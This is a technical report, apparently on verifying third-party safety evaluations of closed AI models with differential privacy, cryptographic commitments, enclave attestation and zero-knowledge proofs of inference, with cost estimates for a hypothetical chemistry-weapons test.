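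No single epsilon is safe for every purpose. A total epsilon of 1 or less for each person gives a strong privacy guarantee. With a total of 10, an evaluator should rely more on other safeguards and ask for tests with realistic attacks, which can reveal a weakness but can't prove that none exists. Liu and colleagues ran a simple attack on Urania, with an epsilon of 21, to detect whether a sensitive conversation was in the data. Their detector scored 0.53 on Urania and 0.58 on the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is the score for guessing. Because the attack barely worked on either system, it provides little evidence of how well Urania would resist a better one.

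### Common uses and rare incidents

Differential privacy suits safety questions about large groups. Researchers could use it to find out whether more people are asking a chatbot for medical advice, whether teenagers use the chatbot differently from adults, or whether a new model refuses more requests. Each answer would draw on data from thousands of users, so the noise would hardly affect the results.

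It is a poor way to find a single severe incident. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether anyone used a model to plan an attack, and tests the published results for signs of it. If the test gives a false alarm with probability $\alpha$ when there was no such user, the definition limits its chance of detecting one real user to

$$e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta.$$

With an epsilon of 1 and a 5% false alarm rate, the test would catch a lone attacker at most 14% of the time. Better software can't raise that limit, because a method that revealed the attacker would also reveal the vet.

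Small groups are easier to detect. Suppose five people had planned attacks. If the company counted only one category, chosen in advance, the noise would have a standard deviation of just 1.4, and a published count of 5 would be a useful warning. But nobody could read the conversations to see whether the five people were serious, were writing novels, or had been misclassified.

One reply to this objection is that incident investigators don't need the published data. The company can have a few authorised staff read conversations that its safety software flags, and use differential privacy for the public statistics. This is sensible, but outsiders still depend on the company to find and report its own failures. An outside evaluator should be able to read a sample of flagged conversations in a supervised room, under a contract that allows it to publish its conclusions.

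Researchers can also read conversations that people have agreed to share, such as those in WildChat. This avoids the privacy problem, but someone planning a crime is unlikely to volunteer. For dangerous abilities, it may be better to test the model directly. The chemistry institute can find out whether a model would help make a weapon without waiting for a user to try, though its test can't show how often users ask for that help.

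Researchers can use public statistics to decide what to investigate further. If the number of users discussing self-harm doubles after a company releases a new model, that would justify a closer study of individual conversations. The contract should set out this second stage in advance, because a company could otherwise publish reassuring trends and cite privacy to avoid disclosing any serious incident.

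## Proving to others that the stated test was run on the stated model

Suppose the chemistry institute announces that a closed model gave real help on 36 of its 300 secret questions. A regulator who took no part in the test may have four doubts, each calling for different evidence: whether the agreed code produced this score, whether the code ran on the weights named in the announcement, whether the public uses the same weights, and whether the questions were a serious test.

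| Claim | Best evidence | What an outsider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| This code ran | An attestation report on software that outsiders can rebuild, or a zero-knowledge proof that covers the marking | Whether the code was a good test |
| It ran on these weights | A hash of the weights in the signed report, or a proof tied to a published commitment | Which product the weights belong to |
| The public uses these weights | Attestation or proofs from the live service | Whether users who never check get the same model |
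| The data were real | A commitment published before the test, and the word of someone who inspected the data | Whether the data were honest before the commitment |

### What a commitment can show

To commit to a file $d$, its holder picks a random number $r$ and publishes the hash

$$c = H(r \,\|\, d).$$

Nobody can read the file from $c$, and the holder can't later swap the file without failing the check. The random number stops outsiders from checking guesses at the contents by hashing them, which matters for something as short as a test question.

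The institute could commit to each question separately and then hash the results in pairs until one hash remains. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, it could later reveal any question and prove that it was in the original set using at most nine other hashes. A regulator could pick ten questions at random and read them while the other 290 stayed secret.

Cryptography can show that an input matches a commitment, but not that the input was honest. If the institute committed to 300 trivial questions, or the owner to a specially cautious model, every check would still pass. Someone has to inspect the data. For example, an independent chemist could read the questions in confidence and sign the commitment. Committing early helps with user logs. A company that publishes a hash of its logs every month can't rewrite an old month's logs undetected after a researcher asks about them, though it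 could have left conversations out from the start.

The signed record also has to cover everything that shaped the answers. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes such a record for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. It links the model, scoring rules, prompt template and output to two hashes of the application, one of the original file and one of the cleaned-up text that the model read. An auditor could use these hashes to check whether the agency had cut something, but would have to repeat the cleaning because it happens outside the enclave. The chemistry test also needs a hash of the prompt template, because a line such as "refuse if unsure" could change the score even if the questions and weights stayed the same.

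### Attestable Audits, from test to user

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-stage system that connects a test result to the answers people later receive. Each stage runs in a fresh enclave.

1. **Prepare the model.** This stage is optional. The owner checks the enclave's attestation report and sends its model in encrypted form. Software in the enclave makes a smaller copy that stores each weight with fewer bits, a process called quantisation. It then publishes a signed record with the hashes of both versions, which shows that one came from the other.

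2. **Run the audit.** The owner sends the model and the auditor sends the test code and questions, all encrypted. The code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the enclave, and produces one overall result. The enclave signs a record that ties this result to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a transparency log, a public list whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed.

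3. **Serve the model.** A new enclave downloads the records from the log and includes them in its own attestation report. The owner loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the hash doesn't match. A user checks the report and sends an encrypted question. The answer comes back with a signed record of the model, the audit result, the question and the reply, which the user can take to a regulator if something is wrong.

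In the paper's pseudocode for the audit, the signature covers the hashes of the model and the test but not the result. This is probably a mistake, since the result is part of the record described in the text. Anyone building the system should check that the signature covers the result, because otherwise a dishonest operator could attach any score to a genuine signature.

Quantisation creates a larger problem, because the design lets an owner test the smaller, quantised copy and serve the full model, on the grounds that the copy is a fair approximation. The signed record proves where the copy came from, but not that it behaves like the full model. An institute worried about dangerous abilities should test the version that people will use.

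A public log makes bad results harder to hide, but only if it records each test before anyone knows the score. Otherwise, an owner who hosts the enclave could cut its connection to keep an embarrassing result out of the log. The institute could therefore withhold the key that decrypts its questions until the log shows the hashes of the model and the test. If no result followed, readers would know that someone had abandoned the run. They could also count the versions of the model the owner had tested. The log's operator should be independent of the owner, and outsiders should keep copies so that the operator can't show different versions of the log to different people.

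### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic replies. They also ran the same benchmarks on ordinary processors and, with the 16-bit model, on a GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
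|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| L40S GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. Most of the difference came from running a language model without a GPU, and the enclave itself only about doubled the price.

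Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead "as small as 5×" with a GPU enclave. That estimate now looks cautious, since Pour Demain's later trial of a far larger model took only about a third longer inside one. The accuracy figures also give reason to doubt that a quantised copy can stand in for the original model, although the GPU run differed in both precision and how much text the model could read at once.

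In the prototype, Amazon supplied the enclave technology and ran the machines, so outsiders would have to trust one company for both. The paper also assumes that encrypted memory stops attackers who have physical access to the hardware. The attacks of autumn 2025 weakened that assumption for Intel and AMD enclaves.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

If the weights were public, anyone could rerun the model to check an answer, as *zkComposer* (2026) points out. A zero-knowledge proof offers similar assurance while the weights stay secret, and it doesn't depend on protected hardware.

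1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on a question and keeps the intermediate values.
3. It uses those values to produce a proof that the committed weights give this answer to this question.
4. Anyone with the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof can run a program to check it.

Checking can take far less work than repeating the computation. Suppose the owner claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives $C$. Once the owner has committed to all three, the checker picks a random list of numbers $r$ and tests whether

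$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 3\\ 1 & 4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 1\\ 2 & 6\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}16 & 20\\ 13 & 25\end{pmatrix},\quad r = \begin{pmatrix}7\\ 11\end{pmatrix}.$$

Modulo 97, both sides equal (41, 75). If the owner had changed the 25 to 26, the right side would be (41, 86) and the check would fail. A false table can pass only if $r$ cancels the error. The chance of that is at most 1 in 97 here and negligible with the much larger numbers that real systems use. For tables with 8,192 rows and columns, the check takes about 2,700 times less work than the multiplication.

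Real systems extend this idea so that the checker can test hidden tables through their commitments. They use lists of permitted inputs and outputs to handle awkward steps such as softmax. Producing the proof still takes a lot of computation, because the owner has to commit to an enormous number of intermediate values.

### The largest models proved so far

South, Camuto and colleagues showed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) how to combine proofs of a model's outputs over a whole dataset into a certificate for its benchmark score. But in April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs prohibitively slow for models with tens of billions of parameters.

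That changed in November, when Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the aim is for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proofs for 32-billion-parameter dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

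| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 59 s for 1,024 tokens on one H100 GPU | 18.8 MB | 17 s on 24 processor threads |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 141 MB | 19 s on one core |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

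FlashProve's advertised speed of about 110 tokens per second counts prompt tokens and applies to batches of 24 requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that each batch takes about 222 seconds. Solberg, who built a rival system, notes that under FlashProve's default settings each proof checks only one new token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than whether the token was the model's top choice.

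A multiple-choice question can be answered with one token. If the institute's 300 questions were all multiple-choice and each fit within the 1,024-token limit, a single GPU could prove all the answers in about 48 minutes. The proofs would take up 5.6 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take about an hour and a half.

Sable checks a whole reply, including the random choice of each word and where the reply ends. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. For now, Sable therefore suits open models.

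A proof from either FlashProve or Sable may not cover the model the public uses, because both systems prove an integer version of the model. A proof needs exact arithmetic, but computers normally run language models with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding varies with the software and with how it groups requests. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B made a different top choice from the original for 13.7% of tokens, and FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the 16-bit model on 6.8% and 9.4% of tokens in two sets of text. If an owner proved the integer version but served the original, the proof would not show what its customers were using.

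In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving replies from ordinary, unmodified serving software. The method is still far from practical for large closed models, since a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

Proving a random sample of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that proves only some of a model's layers, and reports a single run on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. Sampling catches an owner that swaps the whole model, because the weights in any sampled layer would not match the commitment. It is less likely to catch a small change. If the owner falsified one layer out of 80 and the checker tested eight, the checker would have a 10% chance of catching the fraud on each answer. The owner also must not be able to choose or predict the sample, or it could keep trying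 until the sample missed the altered layer.

### Attestation or proof

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | From under 7% to about a third in published GPU tests | 72 to 94 times ordinary inference for FlashProve |
| What outsiders must trust | The chip maker, the enclave's software and whoever can touch the machine | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof |
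| Test questions | Can stay hidden from the owner | The owner normally sees them |
| What it can cover | Almost any program, including marking code | The model's arithmetic, and marking code only if programmers convert it too |

Someone who steals an attestation key can forge the evidence for a whole test, whereas an owner with complete control of its machines can't make a valid proof of a false answer. Outsiders can also recheck a proof years later without asking whether a key has leaked since. After a leak, an attestation report is more credible if a public log shows that it existed beforehand.

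Proofs still depend on correct software. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that their protocol works as intended, and they also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean. But Pogorelec reports that the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

Attestation suits the chemistry test better, mainly because a proof wouldn't hide the questions from the owner. Proofs may be more useful afterwards. During the test, the enclave could compute a FlashProve-style commitment to the weights and sign a record that it tested those weights. The owner could then use the commitment to prove that later answers came from the same weights, and users would not need to trust the hardware that served them.

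### Linking the tested model to the live service

If the public service ran in enclaves, as in the third stage of Attestable Audits, users' software could compare the service's hash with the one in the audit record. But an owner could send users who check to the tested model and everyone else to a cheaper one. The Gemini trials didn't show whether the public service used the tested weights.

Random checks would make selective cheating risky. The owner would commit to every reply as it sent it, and an outside body would later choose which ones it had to prove. If the owner used a substitute for a share $s$ of replies, the chance that $n$ checks would all miss it is

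$$(1-s)^n.$$

With 300 checks, an owner that cheated on 1% of replies would escape detection about 5% of the time. FlashProve can produce proofs after the model has answered, so these checks needn't slow the service. At FlashProve's current overhead, proving one reply in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 9% to the computation required.

A lighter alternative is to fingerprint the model's activations. The fingerprints in *TOPLOC* take up 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, and in the paper's tests they detected changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision without any errors. The checker needs the model's weights to recompute a fingerprint, so outsiders normally can't do the checking. For a closed model, an enclave that held the audited weights could do it, but the owner would have to keep the enclave available after the test.

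A service can differ from the one tested even if the weights match. The owner may have changed the system prompt, removed a filter that blocks questions about weapons, given the model a search tool, or allowed it more time to reason. Song lists the hidden prompt and the reasoning budget among the things that customers of a closed model can't verify. If the institute tested the model behind a strict filter and the owner later relaxed the filter, the hash of the weights would stay the same, but the published score would be misleading.

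The audit record should therefore contain separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the settings. One combined hash would show that something had changed, but not what. Some companies already do part of this. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service whose public attestation policy names the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. A system prompt that includes the date changes every day, so the owner should hash the fixed template and record the changing parts separately. If a filter is a separate model, the record should include its own hash and evidence that the answers passed through it.

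A hash also can't show whether a change was important, so the contract has to specify which changes require a new test. New weights or a weaker filter would justify repeating all 300 questions, while a small edit to the system prompt might need only a random 50. Until the institute has run the new test, the public log should list the old score under the old hashes and mark the current service as untested.

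## Estimating the cost in computing time, money and staff time

An owner and an evaluator are more likely to repeat a test after each important change if every run is cheap. In published tests, GPU enclaves ran from about 1% to more than a third slower than unprotected GPUs. For a short evaluation, even the largest slowdown adds little to the bill, and contracts, set-up and code review cost far more.

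### Where an enclave loses time

A GPU does its own calculations at almost full speed inside an enclave. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that protected mode slowed a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's B300 GPU by only 0.12%.

The delay occurs because the enclave has to encrypt traffic between the processor and the GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests, the speed of sending data to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Each transfer, however small, also adds a fixed delay, and transfers that would normally overlap have to run one at a time.

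Instructions to the GPU take the same route. Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai, an enclave company, found that each one took about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). A model works in steps, each of which adds one token to every answer in the batch. If a step needs $n$ instructions, each with an extra cost $c$, and normally takes time $t$, the enclave lengthens it by the fraction

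$$\frac{nc}{t}.$$

For a model with 9 billion parameters, a step needed about 185 instructions and normally took 4.5 milliseconds. The formula gives a slowdown of 49%, close to the 51% that Asad and Grunseid measured.

A larger batch gives the GPU more work for each instruction. If the step took 22 milliseconds and needed the same instructions, the slowdown would be only 10%. Software can also reduce the number of instructions with CUDA Graphs, which records a sequence of instructions once and replays it with a single command. In a simplified model of text generation, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

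Yin and Wang, who work for the enclave company Phala, blame small data transfers instead. When they ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a B300, about 1,100 small copies to the GPU accounted for nearly all of a 26% loss of speed. They used a different model and GPU from Asad and Grunseid, so each explanation may be right for its own system.

Ordinary software settings can make the problem worse. The serving program vLLM normally prepares one step while it collects the results of the previous one, but this slows it down when transfers can't overlap. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed by turning this feature off.

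### How much speed different tests lost

The table shows the percentage fall in tokens generated per second.

| Test | GPU and model | Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) | 1 H100, Llama-2 7B | Various batch sizes and prompt lengths | 4.4–7.5% |
| *OpenPcc* (2026) | 1 H100, Llama-3 8B | 128-token answers, batches of up to 64 | 3.8% (median) |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 1 H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
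| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 1 H100, Qwen3-30B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues (2026) | 1 H200, Llama-3.1-8B | 128-token prompts and answers, batches of 1 to 64 | About 26–39% |
| Yin and Wang (2026) | B300, several models | From light online use to heavy generation | 1.1–27.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026) | 8 B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion) | 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
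| NVIDIA (2026) | B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

Two of these results need converting before they can be compared with the others. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but these figures measure the extra time needed for the same work. A fall in speed of $x$ lengthens a job by $x/(1-x)$, so a 15% fall means about 17.7% more time. Schambach and colleagues report an overhead of 35% to 63%. This also seems to be extra time, because they found that the delay between tokens rose by 35% to 74%.

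Larger batches reduced the loss both in *Confidential LLM Inference* and in the tests by Schambach and colleagues. The size of the loss differed, though Schambach and colleagues describe their results as similar. They ran a small, compressed model on a faster GPU, so fixed overhead probably took up more of each step. Yin and Wang saw this effect when the same software and workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

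The lowest figures come from tuned systems. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes several software changes made for protected mode. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34% to 39% with a standard version of the serving program SGLang on one GPU, but under 1% with a patched version and a different model. An evaluator should therefore ask which software produced an advertised figure.

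Trask and colleagues put the overhead of their system for the Gemini trials at "less than 5%". They cite a 2023 post by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, rather than their own measurements. Wang and colleagues at Mozilla used the same type of Google Cloud machine as the trials, and suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point. Their results are a better guide to how much performance an ordinary user might lose, although Google's own server software may perform differently.

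### Loading, prompt length and several GPUs

Loading a model can take much longer in an enclave because all the weights have to cross the slow connection. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model with the standard software. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by sending the weights through several channels prepared in advance. At the standard rate, a trillion-parameter model with two bytes per parameter would take about two and a half hours to load. An evaluator normally loads the model only once per session, so the loading time matters mainly when the machine restarts often.

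Fixed overhead adds proportionally more time to short prompts. In the *OpenPcc* tests, the wait for the first token rose by 28.9% for a single 32-token prompt, but by less than 1% for 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens each. Attestation took about two seconds and was needed only once per session. The chemistry institute should therefore send its 300 questions in large batches instead of one at a time.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them also slows it down. Encryption reduced the capacity of the links between B200s by 10% to 18%, and small messages took about four times as long. These links are busiest while the model reads the prompt, so longer answers spread the slowdown over more tokens. On eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Using only as many GPUs as the model needs also reduces the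 loss. With four GPUs, the loss was about 1.5%, and they still produced 94% as many tokens as eight.

Fine-tuning depends more on these links. Training on eight GPUs took about 11% to 13% longer in the enclave with the better settings, and 24% longer with one common 8-bit format.

A CPU can be cheaper than a GPU for running a small model. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, a GPU enclave cost up to twice as much per token as an enclave on a modern Intel CPU when Llama-2 7B handled few requests at once. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128. The Intel CPU had built-in hardware for matrix calculations and far more cores than the Amazon Nitro prototype, which may explain why that prototype was so expensive.

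### The cost of recording GLM-5.1's internals

Pour Demain tested vllm-lens on GLM-5.1, using eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave made ordinary inference 6.7% slower and inference with activation recording 33.4% slower. They also give a set of timings that seem to come from another model.

| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Graphs on, no recording | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
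| CUDA Graphs off, no recording | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| CUDA Graphs off, with recording | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The slowdown comes mainly from losing CUDA Graphs, a feature that lets the GPU replay a recorded sequence of instructions. vllm-lens copies the activations by running a short piece of Python code at each layer. The GPU skips this code during a replay, so vllm-lens has to turn CUDA Graphs off. The processor then sends hundreds of separate instructions for each token, and the enclave delays every one. Turning off CUDA Graphs without copying any activations caused almost the same slowdown, so the copying added little.

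The percentages understate how much computing time recording adds. Recording inside the enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as the 0.445 seconds for ordinary inference outside it. Most of this increase would occur even without an enclave, because recording alone made the work about 3.5 times slower.

McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off CUDA Graphs only for the layers that researchers want to record, but they haven't tested this. The institute could avoid much of the delay with the existing software by recording the vectors first and then generating the answers in a separate run with recording off, because its probe needs only one vector from each prompt.

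### Models that need several machines

NVIDIA's protected mode covers up to eight GPUs in one server. Companies often spread a large model across more than eight. DaoCloud's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), for example, describes running GLM-5.2 on 24 B300s in three ordinary servers. But DaoCloud wanted fast replies for many users, whereas an evaluator mainly needs enough memory to hold the model.

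Eight B300s have about 2,300 gigabytes of memory in total. A trillion-parameter model in 16-bit format takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, so it would just fit, with limited room for the test itself. A model twice that size would need a second server or a compressed copy.

Protected machines exchange data much more slowly than ordinary ones. Protected mode blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network, so data has to pass through the CPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* puts the limit at 3 gigabytes per second for single-GPU machines, compared with 40 without protection. The network traffic also needs its own encryption, which can add up to 90% overhead.

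A small test might still be practical if each machine held a block of consecutive layers. For a model with a width of 8,192, the activations passed between two machines are about 16 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. Sending them at 3 gigabytes per second would take 5.5 milliseconds, so the connection wouldn't be the main obstacle. Splitting each layer across machines would require sending far more data.

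These are only estimates, because neither Yin and Wang nor Asad and Grunseid measured a model running across several protected machines. A newer standard, TDISP, could bring the GPU and the network card inside the same protection and restore the direct route between them, but it wasn't available on the system Asad and Grunseid tested.

Attestation also doesn't cover everything on large servers. On the B300 server, the host runs the software that controls the connections between GPUs, and Yin and Wang found that a customer can't verify that software through attestation. An evaluator who distrusts the host should count this as a security risk of using several GPUs.

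### A budget for the chemistry test

Suppose the institute asks each of its 300 questions ten times and the answers average 2,000 tokens, for a total of 6 million tokens. An eight-GPU server that normally generates 2,000 tokens per second would take 50 minutes. If the enclave adds 20% to that time, the run takes an hour.

GPU prices vary widely between suppliers, so the budget uses an assumed price of $10 per GPU-hour, not a quoted one. For comparison, *Confidential LLM Inference* gives the purchase price of an H100 as about $30,000. Spread over three years of constant use, that is $1.14 an hour before electricity, the rest of the server and the supplier's profit. The staff hours are also assumed, and the budget counts them at $100 an hour. It leaves out writing and marking the questions, which the institute would have to do for any test.

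| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | 8 GPUs for 1 hour | $80 |
| Set-up and trial runs | 8 GPUs for 39 hours | $3,120 |
| Contract | 40 staff hours on each side | $8,000 |
| Preparing the software and checking attestation | 80 staff hours | $8,000 |
| Code review | 30 staff hours on each side | $6,000 |
| Output check | Two checkers for half an hour each | $100 |
| **Total** | | **$25,300** |

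Staff time makes up 87% of the total, and the contract and code review alone make up 55%. The enclave's slowdown adds only about $13 to the test run. Even a 63% slowdown would add $42, and recording activations throughout would raise the cost of the run to about $325. Cryptographic methods can be far slower, taking minutes or hours per token on large models.

The output check is cheap because the institute releases a single number. Checking sample answers as well might take experts several days.

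The budget fits Trask and colleagues' view that legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck, but they don't say how many hours the Gemini trials took. The 2024 rehearsal is a poor guide to staff time because its 28-minute approval process involved only public assets, but it is more useful for estimating the computing cost. Beers and Toner say the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. That much time on the server in this budget would cost at most $160.

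Computing would cost as much as staff time if the institute rented the server for about 276 hours, or eleven and a half days. The rental could run that long by accident, because in the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, both sides review the code after the enclave has started. A week of idle server time during the review would cost $13,440, more than the contract. The two sides should therefore finish most of the review before renting the GPUs, then use attestation to confirm that the enclave is running the code they approved.

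A long agent test could also reverse the balance, because running 24 GPUs for two weeks would cost about $81,000 at the assumed price, more than three times the whole budget for the chemistry test.

The largest cost missing from the budget may be the owner's engineering work. The budget assumes the model already runs on NVIDIA GPUs with software the institute can accept. If the owner had to replace proprietary code, as Google would have had to for Gemini, and this took one engineer three months (about 500 hours), it would add $50,000.

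Much of this work is necessary only once. If the institute tested the owner's next model with the same contract and mostly the same code, it might need eight hours on the server and 41 hours of staff time. The second test would cost $4,740, less than a fifth as much as the first. Reusing the contract and the code would save far more than making the enclave faster.
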